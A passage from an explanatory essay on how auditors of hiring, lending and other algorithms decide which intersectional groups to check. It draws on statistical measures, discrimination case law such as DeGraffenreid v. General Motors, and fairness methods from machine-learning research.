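Kanubala and Valera, in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness* (2025), measure the effect of a combination by what is left after adding up the separate effects. For race and sex, the interaction is

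P(Black women) − P(Black men) − P(white women) + P(white men)

where each P is a group's probability of a favourable decision. Two invented programs show what this adds to an ordinary audit.

| | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 60% | 45% | 45% | 30% | 0 |
| Program B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 30% | −30 points |

Program A takes 15 points from women and 15 from Black people, so Black women lose 30. Program B penalises only Black women. Differential fairness gives both programs the same ε because it uses only the highest and lowest rates.

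To test existing measures, Kanubala and Valera generated five sets of 10,000 loan decisions: one without bias, one with bias on a single attribute, one with two separate biases, one with only an interaction, and one with all of these biases combined. The measures rose as an interaction grew stronger, but they were higher for separate biases than for an interaction alone. Kanubala and Valera conclude that these measures cannot distinguish separate biases from an interaction and may understate discrimination that exists only at an intersection.

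The ranking is weak evidence, since they drew each dataset once and chose the strength of each bias by hand. Their interaction dataset also doesn't fit their definition, which requires that neither attribute has any effect on average. A penalty that falls only on Black women also lowers the average for all women, by 15 points in Program B if half of women are Black. The classifier that accepts only Black men and white women does fit the definition. But the table shows, without relying on the experiment, that the measures conflate the two kinds of bias.

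An auditor who plans to stop dividing groups when interactions vanish must first choose a scale, because an interaction can exist in percentage points but not in ratios. Suppose a program accepts 40% of white men, 20% of white women, 20% of Black men and 10% of Black women. White women and Black men are each accepted at a rate 20 points below white men's, so adding the two gaps predicts a rate of 0% for Black women. Their actual rate is 10%, so the interaction is +10 points. In ratios there is no interaction, because each attribute halves the rate and the two together quarter it.

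A program can also be unfair without an interaction between race and sex. Program A accepts Black women half as often as white men. An auditor has grounds to stop dividing only because separate checks by race and by sex would already have exposed both biases.

### How much variation lies between groups

With five yes-or-no attributes there are 26 possible interactions, from pairs up to all five together. *Understanding unequal ageing* lists problems with estimating each one in an ordinary regression, including small groups and results that are hard to interpret. Health researchers increasingly use multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy (MAIHDA), where "discriminatory accuracy" means how well group membership predicts an outcome. According to *Intersectional inequality in general and central obesity*, the framework came from research on places and institutions,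 Evans and colleagues popularised its use for intersectional groups, and Merlo supplied the acronym.

Researchers first sort people into strata, one for each combination of attributes, and fit a model in which every stratum has its own average. This splits the variation in the outcome into a part between strata and a part within them. The main result is

share between strata = V(between) / (V(between) + V(within))

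Researchers then add the separate effects of the attributes to the model. Any variation between strata that these effects don't explain measures the interactions. The model pools each stratum's estimate as described above. *Intersectional relationships between age, sex, ethnicity, nationality and experience of racism* explains that the method treats these attributes as social contexts rather than traits of individuals. *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity* covers both continuous and yes-or-no outcomes.

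In *Understanding intersectional inequality in access to primary care providers using multilevel analysis*, 23.2% of the variation in whether people had a primary care provider lay between strata. Age alone accounted for 48.4% of that part, immigration status for 17.8%, income for 5.9%, race for 5.1% and gender for 5.0%. The attributes were added one at a time, so these figures need not sum to their combined share, but they total 82%. Most of the inequality between strata therefore seems to come from the separate attributes, which leaves limited room for interactions.

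MAIHDA can show whether finer strata capture much more of the variation. Humbert (2024), in *Methodological insights into multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy*, used increasingly complex strata to analyse a survey of over 42,000 people about gender-based violence in European research organisations. The share of variation between strata was not significantly related to their number. Extra divisions seem to have added little overall for that outcome, although the result might differ for another.

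A group can be severely wronged even when only a small share of the variance in decisions lies between groups. If a program refuses everybody in a group that makes up 1% of the population and accepts half of everybody else, that share is only about 1%. The method summarises inequality across a population, so an auditor who stops because the share is low may miss the one stratum that needed attention. *Understanding unequal ageing* also describes a dispute in which Lizotte and colleagues question what the models reveal about intersectional disadvantage, and Evans and colleagues reply that the concerns are unfounded.

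### When missing evidence becomes missing protection

Kong's objection to ignoring small groups applies fully here. If an employer has long turned away disabled Black women, few of them will appear in its records, and a statistical test will find no proof of discrimination against them. An employer that excluded them more severely is therefore less likely to be found to have discriminated.

An experiment in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* shows how large the effect can be. The researchers created artificial groups, some treated fairly and others with a true positive rate 15 points too low, and counted how often the training data provided strong enough evidence to certify a disparity.

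| Real gap | Average number of positive cases | Groups certified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 105 | 7% |
| 15 points | 6 | 11% |
| 15 points | 34 | 45% |
| 15 points | 204 | 98% |

With six positive cases, the test certified badly treated groups hardly more often than fairly treated ones. An auditor who took "not certified" to mean "fair" would have cleared nearly nine in ten of the badly treated groups.

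One reply is to reverse the burden of proof, as the pessimist does, so that missing data count against the program. This removes the incentive to avoid collecting data, but it can require more data than anybody has. If a program is 80% accurate for a group and the standard is 70%, the auditor needs about 190 members to have a 95% chance of showing that it passes. For 2,592 groups of equal size, that is nearly half a million people. Rejecting every program that can't be shown to pass could also hurt the people the rule is meant to protect, if the alternative is an unaudited human decision-maker.

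Another reply is to collect more data, especially on the groups that lack it. This works when a group is rare in the records but not in the population, but not when the group itself is tiny. Records of applicants also cannot include people who never applied because they expected a refusal. Himmelreich and colleagues add that privacy can be a good reason not to collect more data, but keeping up the appearance of fairness is a bad one.

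*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends a third verdict, "unresolved", for groups where the data can neither establish nor rule out mistreatment. For each such group, the auditor would publish the raw disparity, the group's size and the smallest disparity the test could have detected. The auditor would then look for other kinds of evidence in the rules of the decision procedure, the information it uses and documented practice. Some of the shelters that Crenshaw described turned away women who spoke no English. An auditor with records of only three such women could not have proved a disparity from the numbers, but could have read the rule that excluded them.

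## Protecting the groups that law and society recognise

Under the statistical rules, a group can lose its protection because too few of its members appear in the records. Legislators and courts instead name the protected characteristics in advance, and a group stays protected regardless of how many of its members appear in an employer's files. An auditor can adopt such a list, check the groups it defines and ignore further divisions.

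The list of legally protected groups is public, so an employer can find out before buying a hiring program which comparisons matter, and an applicant can find out which complaints a court will hear. Neither side can invent groups after seeing the results. Legislators also had a reason to list race and not birth month: people were enslaved, segregated and excluded from jobs because of their race.

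### Socially salient groups

In *Born Free and Equal?* (2014), the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen offers a general principle for deciding which groups belong on a list by tying discrimination to socially salient groups. A group is socially salient if seeing somebody as a member affects how people treat that person across a wide range of settings. Race and sex qualify because employers, landlords, police officers and strangers all respond to them. People born on a Tuesday are not a socially salient group, since hardly anyone knows which weekday a colleague was born on. If a hiring program happened to reject more of them, they would be worse off with that employer, but they wouldn't meet the same obstacle at the bank and in court.

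This gives Kong's hiring company a reason to treat its two unsuccessful groups differently. Few people outside the company think of Asian male citizens with West Coast degrees as a kind of person, but stereotypes about Asian women are common and affect them in many places.

Salience is a matter of degree, so it does not give an exact stopping point. Black women are a salient group in the United States, and disabled Black women may be too. But people may react to each characteristic of disabled Black women over 60 who grew up abroad without having any attitude to the combination. Salience also changes with time and place. Left-handedness mattered more when schools forced children to write with their right hands. An employer who refuses to hire anyone with green eyes seems to wrong them, although eye colour has little effect on the rest of their lives. A defender of the principle can say the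 refusal is unfair for some other reason, but an audit limited to salient groups would miss it.

### *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, but it does not mention combinations of these characteristics. In the 1970s, American courts had to decide whether it also protects groups defined by a combination.

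The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit recounts in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977) that General Motors employed one Black woman at its St. Louis plant before 1970, as a janitor. The company admitted that until May 1970 it had kept women off the assembly line, except where they could go home after nine hours without disrupting production. It blamed state laws that limited women's working hours. It employed some women to make seats and upholstery, but none was Black.

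General Motors then hired 6 Black women for production work in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973. By late 1973 it had 155 Black women among about 8,500 workers, or 1.8%. According to statistics the court noted, Black women made up nearly 22% of the population of metropolitan St. Louis.

In January 1974, during a recession, the company cut its workforce from 8,561 to 6,378. Its agreement with the union required it to lay off the most recently hired workers first. Everybody hired after May 24, 1968 lost their jobs, including every Black woman in production. Emma DeGraffenreid had applied in 1968, but General Motors did not hire her until June 1973 and laid her off seven months later. She and four other Black women sued the company and the union. They argued that the seniority rule, though it mentioned neither race nor sex, continued the effects of the earlier exclusion of Black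 women.

Judge Wangelin ruled against the five women in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div.* (1976), in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri. He would consider race discrimination or sex discrimination, but not a combination of the two. He found no past sex discrimination that the seniority rule could perpetuate, partly because General Motors had employed women before the Civil Rights Act took effect, though Crenshaw points out that those women were white. He thought the race claim might have merit but wanted it joined to another race case against the company. The women objected that theirs was not purely a race claim. When the other judge refused to combine the cases, Judge Wangelin dismissed the whole suit.

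Crenshaw quotes the judge in DeGraffenreid v. General Motors, who said that Congress had not meant to give Black women "greater standing than, for example, a black male". He feared the creation of new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination".

This is a version of the regress, but a court has to consider only the group that a plaintiff brings before it, not every combination, and she still has to prove her case. The five women wanted a remedy for an exclusion that had not affected white women in the same way. They did not ask for more protection than Black men had.

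The appeals court upheld part of the decision, but for different reasons, and reversed another part and sent it back. Its judges wrote that they did "not subscribe entirely" to Judge Wangelin's reasoning, and they relied on two Supreme Court opinions issued after the parties had submitted the case. *Lam's Legacy*, a law review note about a later case, overstates the ruling when it says that the appeals court affirmed the holding that Black women were not a special class.

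### When a narrow group costs evidence

Even a court that accepts a combined group can make discrimination against it hard to prove. Crenshaw describes *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, in which a Black woman alleged race and sex discrimination in promotions. Her statistics showed a large gap between men and women in supervisory jobs. The court decided that she could not represent all the company's women, because she had complained of discrimination as a Black woman and not simply as a woman. She therefore could not use the figures for all women.

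The court then counted only Black women whom it considered qualified. Promoting two of them would have brought their share of supervisors up to the expected level, and the court would not infer discrimination from so small a shortfall. Moore faced the same problem as an auditor with too little data, except that the court had created the shortage by refusing to look at the larger group.

In *Payne v. Travenol*, two Black women sued on behalf of all Black workers at a pharmaceutical plant. The court narrowed the class to Black women. It later found extensive racial discrimination but awarded back pay and seniority only to the women, not to the plant's Black men.

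Crenshaw anticipates the charge that she wants Black women to count as both the same as other women and different from them, and replies that both can be true. She compares discrimination to an accident at a crossroads, which may involve cars from one direction or several. A Black woman may suffer sex discrimination, race discrimination, both at once, or discrimination aimed at Black women in particular. An auditor can allow for this by reporting the rates for women, Black people and Black women side by side. Allowing for it in a lawsuit is harder, because the choice of group also determines whom a plaintiff may represent and who receives compensation.

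### Later courts and the limit of two

Dafro Jefferies, a Black woman, worked for a non-profit organisation in Houston and applied for several promotions. Every post went to a man or to a woman who was not Black. The last went to a Black man. The trial court found no race discrimination because the man chosen was Black, and no sex discrimination partly because women held 16 of the 36 supervisory posts. It did not consider whether the organisation discriminated against Black women.

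The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit corrected this in *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980). The majority held that good treatment of Black men and white women is irrelevant to a claim of discrimination against Black women. They noted that Title VII lists protected characteristics with "or", which they read as covering any or all of them, and that the House of Representatives had rejected an amendment limiting the ban to discrimination based "solely" on sex. They also relied on "sex plus" cases, in which courts had stopped employers from singling out married women or mothers of young children. They reasoned that it would be illogical to protect those women but not Black women, since race is itself a protected characteristic.

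Judge Randall, who wrote the opinion, disagreed with her colleagues on this point in a note. She wrote that the "sex plus" cases paired sex with a characteristic that the law did not protect, so they did not settle how to prove a claim based on two protected ones. She wanted the trial court to examine that question first. The majority did not find that Jefferies had suffered discrimination, but sent her combined claim back for new findings.

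Her complaint had also mentioned that she was "up in age", but nobody pursued the age claim at trial, so the judges did not have to decide how to treat a third characteristic.

That question came up in *Judge v. Marsh* (1986), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Rosabelle Judge, a Black woman, worked on equal employment opportunity for the US Army in Germany. She said she had been denied four promotions, which went to two Black men and two white women, so checking race and sex separately would have shown nothing wrong. She lost at trial. Her supervisor had given her a C on a part of her evaluation that required a B for promotion, and the court accepted that he had judged her only on her performance.

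The court also limited the reasoning in *Jefferies* by allowing a plaintiff to combine only two protected characteristics. The judge compared unlimited combinations to a many-headed Hydra, echoing a worry that Judge Wangelin had expressed ten years earlier. The limit is easy to apply but hard to derive from the statute. If "or" means "any or all of the listed characteristics", as the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit held, it covers three as well as two. The best argument for stopping at two is that courts and employers need to keep cases manageable, but that doesn't show that people who combine three characteristics suffer less.

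In 1994, the federal appeals court for the western states went further than *Jefferies*. Maivân Clech Lâm, a Vietnamese woman, had applied to direct a programme at the University of Hawaiʻi's law school. The trial court ruled against her because the university had favourably considered an Asian man and a white woman. The appeals judges reversed the decision and criticised the lower court for giving racism and sexism an "almost mathematical treatment". Lâm's lawyer on appeal, Catherine Fisk, later said that some faculty members objected to Lâm because she was more outspoken than they thought an Asian American woman should be. If so, their prejudice concerned her race and sex together, and comparing her with Asian men or white women could not have revealed it.

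*Lam's Legacy* finds that courts bound by this decision have often ignored it, and that the Supreme Court has never directly ruled on whether Title VII covers combined claims. State courts are still hearing the argument. The National Women's Law Center (NWLC), an advocacy group, asked a Maryland court to recognise such claims under state and county law, in a brief described in its *Cheung v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2024). In March 2026 the court upheld the dismissal of the case in an unreported opinion that sets no precedent.

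In a sample of decisions made without a trial, Kotkin found that employers won 96% of cases alleging several kinds of discrimination, compared with 73% of discrimination cases generally. *Lam's Legacy* treats these as figures for intersectional claims, but somebody can allege race, sex and age discrimination separately without claiming that they interact. People with weak cases may also list more grounds. The figures therefore don't show how much of the gap is due to the way the law treats combinations.

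### Thresholds in regulations

Regulators have also written rules for where to stop dividing groups. The 1978 federal guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule compare selection rates by race, sex or ethnic group. A ratio below 80% may not count as evidence of adverse impact if it rests on small numbers, and a ratio above 80% may count if the difference is statistically and practically significant. The guidelines therefore list the groups to compare and use statistics to help decide which differences matter.

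Rules that New York City adopted in 2023 require employers who use automated hiring tools to get an independent audit that compares selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. Two sexes and seven racial or ethnic categories make 14 intersectional groups. The rules do not require auditors to check age or disability. They also set no minimum ratio between groups' selection rates, so an employer has to publish the ratios but can keep using a tool whose ratios are poor.

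An auditor in New York may omit the ratio for a category that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must explain why and report the category's size and selection rate. Black women were 1.8% of the workforce at General Motors in 1973. If they made up the same share of applicants in a modern audit, the auditor could omit their ratio. Like size weighting, the threshold depends on a group's share, not its number of members, so an auditor could also omit the ratio for a group of 900 people out of 50,000. A reader could still calculate the missing ratio from the reported selection rates.

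Section 14 of Britain's Equality Act 2010 covers people who are treated worse because of a combination of two, but no more, of seven characteristics: age, disability, gender reassignment, race, religion or belief, sex and sexual orientation. There are 21 such pairs, compared with 120 possible combinations of two or more. A claimant would not have to prove discrimination on each characteristic separately. But the section covers only direct discrimination, not neutral rules that put a group at a disadvantage, and no government brought it into force for at least fifteen years after Parliament passed it.

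The European Union has moved from rejecting combined claims towards recognising some. In *Parris v. Trinity College Dublin* (2016), a gay lecturer challenged a rule that gave a survivor's pension only to partners of members who had married or entered a civil partnership before turning 60. Irish law did not recognise civil partnerships until he was 64. The EU's Court of Justice found no discrimination by age alone or by sexual orientation alone, and held that combining the two did not create a new category of discrimination.

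The EU's 2023 directive on pay transparency defines intersectional discrimination as discrimination based on sex combined with one or more other grounds protected under two earlier directives, which cover race or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. The combination can include more than two grounds, but it must include sex, and the definition applies only to pay. Member states had until June 2026 to put the directive into national law. Under the directive, this definition does not oblige employers to collect data on grounds other than sex. A Black woman can therefore claim that her employer underpays Black women, even though the employer may have no record of which employees are Black.

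In the United States, an executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability, which applies to neutral practices with unequal results. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. Workers could still sue, because Congress had written disparate impact into Title VII in 1991 and an executive order cannot repeal a statute. But the effect of a list of protected groups is less predictable when employers cannot tell from its text which disparities the government will pursue.

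### Choosing categories by knowledge and experiment

Even when race is on the list, someone has to decide which racial categories to use. In *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022) recommend that developers start from knowledge of the setting and then test their choices. They trained six programs on 2018 census data from California, and five of the programs included a method for improving fairness.

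In one experiment, researchers trained programs with one label for all Asian people and Pacific Islanders, two labels, or more than ten, such as Hmong, Cambodian and Japanese. They then measured the largest difference in true positive rates between the finest groups, whichever labels they had used in training.

The finest labels often did not work best, even though the test used the same groups. In predicting whether somebody's journey to work took more than 20 minutes, the method of Kearns and colleagues produced the smallest gap, 3 percentage points, using only two labels. Wang and colleagues suggest that programs may overfit small groups, or that some groups are similar enough to benefit from shared training data.

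The researchers also tried three ways of handling people who gave their race as "Other": keep them as a separate group, assign each to the racial group of the most similar person in the data, or leave them out of training. Earlier research had found that 97% of people who chose "Other" in the 2000 census also identified as Hispanic, which was a sensible reason to treat them as a real group. Keeping them separate often worked best for predicting employment, but no option was always best for predicting income, so this background knowledge did not settle which option to use.

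Another experiment examined whether developers need data on Black women to make good predictions about them. The researchers trained each program on a single group, using the same number of people each time, and tested them all on Black women. The figures below give the chance, in per cent, that a program ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 50 is no better than guessing. The margins of error are 1 or 2 points.

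| Group used for training | Income | Public health insurance | Travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 75 | 74 | 67 |
| White women | 77 | 71 | 63 |
| Black men | 75 | 73 | 64 |
| White men | 76 | 72 | 59 |

The training group made little difference for income. For travel time, programs trained on Black women did better, especially compared with those trained on white men. The insurance results were similar, but some of the differences are within the margins of error. Wang and colleagues then looked for the best training mixture of Black men and white women. This mixture did almost as well as data that included Black women for insurance but not for travel time, although the researchers call the travel time results somewhat noisy.

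Developers can use experiments like these to decide when to merge groups for training. For audits, Wang and colleagues instead recommend using the finest groups available, showing the uncertainty for small ones, and considering collecting more labels if experts think an important category is missing. Under this advice, auditors stop dividing groups when they run out of recorded categories, which depend on what the data collectors chose to ask.

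### Categories that nobody records

Kong objects that a legal list may stop the regress by leaving out people who need protection. Her example is sexual orientation and gender identity, which American and international law began to protect only recently. The US Supreme Court first read Title VII as covering them in 2020, 56 years after Congress passed the law. For most of that time, an auditor who followed federal employment law would have had no reason to check how employers treated gay or transgender people.

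Leaving out a category can also hide the evidence for adding it. For example, airport scanners flag the nonbinary scholar Costanza-Chock whether the operator presses the male or female button. Kong cites ProPublica's reporting that scanners often raise false alarms over Afros, braids and twists, and she expects Black nonbinary people to face even more of them.

Suppose operators classify 5,000 passengers as women, 40 of whom are nonbinary. The scanner wrongly flags all 40 and 5% of the others, so the false-alarm rate for "women" is 288 in 5,000, or 5.8%. If the rate for men is 5%, the auditor sees a gap of less than one percentage point, even though the scanner wrongly flags every nonbinary passenger in the group.

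Defenders of fixed lists can reply that legislators can amend them and that courts need a rule they can apply now. An employer cannot reasonably be liable for failing to protect a category that nobody had named. Legislators also do not have to wait for statistics, because Costanza-Chock's account and the design of the scanner's buttons are good evidence of a problem before anybody has calculated a rate. These replies only partly answer Kong, because people with little political influence may wait decades for an amendment and have no protection in the meantime.

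Some legislators have already made their lists much longer. The DC Office of Human Rights' *23 Protected Traits Under the DC Human Rights Act* (2026) includes credit information as well as age and colour, and says that people can choose which traits to include in a complaint. Twenty-three traits make 253 pairs and more than eight million combinations of any size. An office that handles complaints can manage this because each complainant names the traits that matter. An auditor who examines a program before anyone complains would still need another reason for choosing which combinations to check.

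## Protecting individuals or unnamed groups

If a fairness rule never mentions traits, an auditor does not have to choose among eight million combinations of them. One such rule requires similar decisions for individuals who are alike in the respects that matter, so it needs a measure of how alike two people are. Another protects every group above a minimum size, including groups that nobody has thought of, but someone has to choose that minimum.

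### Similar people, similar decisions

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed the rule that researchers now call individual fairness. For yes-or-no decisions, it is

|p(x) − p(y)| ≤ d(x, y), for every two people x and y

Here p(x) is the probability that the program accepts x, and d is the similarity measure, or metric. The distance d(x, y) is 0 if the two people are alike in every relevant respect and close to 1 if they are very different.

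Suppose a bank expects to earn $100 by lending to Ana, lose $20 by lending to Ben and lose $50 by lending to Carl. The distance is 0.1 between Ana and Ben, 0.3 between Ben and Carl, and 0.4 between Ana and Carl. The bank would like to accept only Ana, but then her probability of acceptance would exceed Ben's by 1, and the most it can exceed his by is 0.1. The best fair policy is to accept Ana for certain, Ben with probability 0.9 and Carl with probability 0.6, for an expected profit of 100 − 18 − 30 = $52. Lowering all three probabilities by 0.1 would save $7 on Ben and Carl but lose $10 on Ana. With many applicants, linear programming can find the best policy efficiently.

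This rule protects Black women even if nobody lists them as a group. If a Black woman and a Black man have the same credit record, and the metric ignores sex, the distance between them is 0 and the bank must give them the same chance of a loan. Dividing Black women further by disability or age would add no protection, because the rule already covers every pair of people.

The rule also limits the gaps between groups. If an auditor can pair 50 disabled Black women with 50 white men at an average distance of 0.05, the two groups' acceptance rates can differ by at most 5 percentage points, because the gap between two averages cannot exceed the average gap within pairs. Dwork and colleagues prove that if no distance exceeds 1, the smallest average distance any matching can achieve equals the largest gap the rule permits.

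That limit can be very loose when the metric places two groups far apart. In one of their examples, scaled here to 1,000 people, 90 of the 100 members of a minority have low credit scores, as do 90 of the other 900 people. The metric places people with similar scores close together and low scorers far from high scorers. A lender can then offer worse terms to all the low scorers, and so to 90% of the minority and 10% of everybody else, without breaking the rule.

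Individual fairness ends the regress by comparing pairs of people, but only on their recorded features. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) observes that a program that is fair in this sense still generalises between people whose features are the same. Anyone who thinks justice requires judging each case on its own would want to go further.

### Never favouring the less qualified

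Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Learning*, define a person's qualification as the expected benefit to the decision-maker, such as the probability that a borrower repays. They allow a program to give one applicant a better chance than another only if the first is better qualified, so equally qualified people must have equal chances. Groups may still have different acceptance rates if their members' qualifications differ.

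A lender who knew everybody's qualifications could obey this rule by choosing the best applicants and would lose nothing, but a lender who is still learning cannot favour anybody until the evidence justifies it. Suppose the plausible repayment rates for three kinds of applicant are 60% to 80%, 50% to 65% and 40% to 55%. The first kind is clearly better than the third. But the second might be as good as the first or as bad as the third, so it must have the same chance of a loan as each of them, which means all three must have the same chance.

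This slows learning. With k kinds of applicant, an ordinary method starts to do well after about k rounds, but Joseph and colleagues prove that a fair one needs about k³ rounds. For ten kinds, ignoring constants, that is 1,000 rounds instead of 10. If repayment depends on an unknown combination of yes-or-no features, the number of rounds a fair method needs can grow exponentially with the number of features.

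Their first version also relied on groups. It assumed several known populations in which applications relate to qualifications differently, because a test score may mean less in a wealthy population whose students have tutors. *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (2016) drops this assumption and lets an employer hire any number of people from an unsorted pool. But if developers then fit one formula to everybody, its estimates may be wrong when the same score means different things in different populations.

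Kearns and colleagues read the rule as requiring equal error rates between groups of one. If outcomes are yes or no, everybody who would default is equally unqualified, so they must all have the same chance of getting a loan. This chance is each person's false positive rate, calculated over the program's random draws instead of over a group. Likewise, everybody who would repay must have the same false negative rate.

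On this reading, the rule is nearly impossible to satisfy. The program must either separate repayers from defaulters perfectly or give everybody the same chance, as in Stewart's result about equal error rates across every division. If even one repayer and one defaulter have identical records, it must give everybody the same chance. Joseph and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that expected repayment depends on the recorded features in a way the program can learn, such as a weighted sum. Kearns and colleagues protect a large class of groups instead because that requires no such assumption.

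Even when the assumption holds, someone has to decide what counts as qualified. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) criticises Joseph and colleagues for understating how much people disagree about this.

### Every group above a minimum size

The other approach uses loss, a number that measures how badly a program serves somebody. Developers usually train programs to minimise the average loss, and a small group contributes little to that average. They can instead minimise the average loss of the worst-off fraction of people, whoever they are.

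Suppose ten people have losses of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The overall average is 0.35, and the average for the worst-off 20% is (0.9 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.8. No other pair can have a higher average, because these are the two largest losses, and no larger group can either, because adding people with smaller losses lowers the average. So 0.8 is an upper limit on the average loss of each of the 1,013 possible groups of two or more people. *Alpha and Prejudice* (2024) states that, in general, if every group makes up at least a share α of the data, no group's average loss exceeds that of the worst-off share α.

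A group half the minimum size could have up to twice that average loss, so groups below the minimum get weaker protection, as small groups do under size weighting. The same limit applies to every group above the minimum. Which groups get full protection depends on the choice of α, the minimum size, which is easy to overlook.

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, used a closely related method, distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the worst average loss over many possible reweightings of the population. In practice, the method drops losses below a threshold and squares the amount by which the others exceed it. With a threshold of 0.3, a loss of 0.9 counts nine times as much as a loss of 0.5, since 0.6² is 0.36 and 0.2² is 0.04.

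They were also concerned about groups that shrink because a program serves them badly. If a speech recogniser misunderstands people with a minority accent, some of them stop using it, so the next version has less data on them and serves them even worse. In a simulation with two groups, ordinary training became unstable and the minority's accuracy collapsed in most runs after about 300 rounds of retraining, while the robust method kept it at about 80%. The robust method partly answers Kong's worry about people who are rare in the data because of earlier mistreatment, though it cannot help those who were never in the data.

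Hashimoto and colleagues then tested text-prediction systems trained on tweets in African-American English and standard American English. They asked 1,000 crowdworkers to retype tweets in one of the two dialects. For the minority dialect, the robust method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share of workers willing to keep using the system from 70% to 85%. It slightly lowered both figures for the majority dialect. The workers copied assigned tweets rather than writing in their own dialect, and the researchers used their answers to simulate the longer-term effects.

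### When the worst-off are unpredictable

The worst-off fraction may not be a group in any ordinary sense. Suppose 300 of 10,000 training records have the wrong label. An accurate program will have high losses on nearly all of them. If the minimum group size is 5%, the 500 worst-off records could include all 300 of these, and training would mostly teach the program to reproduce the labeling mistakes. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that outliers can easily resemble a minority.

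Correctly labelled cases also cause problems, because some outcomes are unpredictable. Suppose a program's best guess is right for 90% of people, and nothing in the data shows who the other 10% are. The program can follow its guesses or toss a coin for everybody.

| Minimum group size | Worst possible group's error rate, following the guesses | Worst possible group's error rate, tossing a coin |
|---|---|---|
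| 10% | 100% | 50% |
| 20% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 25% | 50% |

If the minimum group size is below 20%, twice the unavoidable error rate, the coin is better for the worst-off group. Martinez, Bertran and colleagues prove in *Blind Pareto Fairness and Subgroup Robustness* that below a critical size, only a random classifier minimises the worst group's loss. *Federated Fairness without Access to Sensitive Groups* (2024) extends the result to a related method. A program that predicts reoffending with 68% accuracy would have a critical size of 64% if every case were equally uncertain, so the method could not usefully protect any minority.

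Naming the groups would avoid much of this drawback. If the only groups of concern were men and women, and the guesses were right for 90% of each, following them would give both groups a 10% error rate. Hashimoto and colleagues call their method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice and admissions, partly because the minorities it protects may not be the ones who have suffered discrimination. It is better suited to speech recognition and text prediction, where the relevant groups may not have been recorded.

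Several later methods reduce the problem but don't remove it. Martinez and colleagues also require that the program cause no unnecessary harm to people outside the worst-off group. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) learns to sort people into groups by their recorded features and trains a separate classifier for each group. Most members of every group should do better with their group's classifier than with a shared one or another group's. Because the features define the groups, mislabelled records cannot form a group just because their losses are high. But developers still have to choose how many groups to allow and what kind of rule may define them, much as Kearns and colleagues choose a class.

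Another response is to measure how much better a program could have done for each group. Suppose a speech recogniser gets 30% of words wrong for people on poor phone lines, which is the best possible, and 20% wrong for people with a regional accent, where 5% is possible. Minimising the largest loss directs all the effort to the phone lines, while minimising the largest regret, the gap between a group's loss and the best achievable for it, directs the effort to the accent. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) treats these goals as different solutions to a bargaining problem between groups, and proposes comparing the share of the possible improvement that each group receives. All these methods require knowing the groups, and the survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) warns that protecting too many groups in this way can badly reduce a program's performance.

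### Who decides which people are similar?

A different difficulty with individual fairness is that somebody has to supply the metric of similarity between people. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) says that defining one would itself mean solving a hard fairness problem. *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) goes further and says that the principle of treating like cases alike is empty until somebody specifies what makes cases alike.

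Dwork and colleagues admit that the metric is one of the hardest parts of their proposal, but they argue that lenders and universities already use metrics, such as credit scores and combinations of grades and test results, and that making them public would let people criticise and improve them. They expect a regulator to impose a metric or a civil rights organisation to propose one. However, in *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025), Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues found no American statute or regulation that put individual fairness into practice.

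Developers could also learn a metric by asking people. *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (2019) shows how to approximate one from a limited number of questions to a fair-minded judge. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026) uses statistical models of rankings for the same purpose, and *FairExpand* (2025) handles networks where the similarity of only some pairs is known. Once developers have a metric, they can use other recent methods, listed in *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026), to prove that a trained program satisfies the rule. In *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, Fleisher (2021) objects that the judges may have implicit biases, and that for many tasks no single distance can combine the different values at stake.

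The experiments so far show some agreement, but not enough to settle the metric. Shah (2026), in *Elicited Adaptation*, had ten people judge the similarity of 500 pairs of Black defendants from the COMPAS data, and did the same for white defendants. Agreement was moderate, at 0.55 and 0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Shah then asked 30 Black and 30 white respondents how much the risk scores of similar defendants could acceptably differ. The typical answers were about 4 and 6 percentage points respectively, but another way of summarising them showed no clear difference between the panels.

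Shah also shows that a limit on scores can achieve little. Before any correction, 22% of the comparisons between similar defendants broke the limit. Moving every score nine tenths of the way towards 50% reduced this to zero, but every defendant stayed on the same side of 50%, so a court using that cutoff would have treated everybody as before. *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (2023) proves more generally that developers can manipulate individual fairness when it applies to scores. Applying the rule to final decisions would close this particular loophole, because a hard cutoff breaks the rule by giving similar people on either side of it probabilities of 0 and 1.

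### How judgments about groups return

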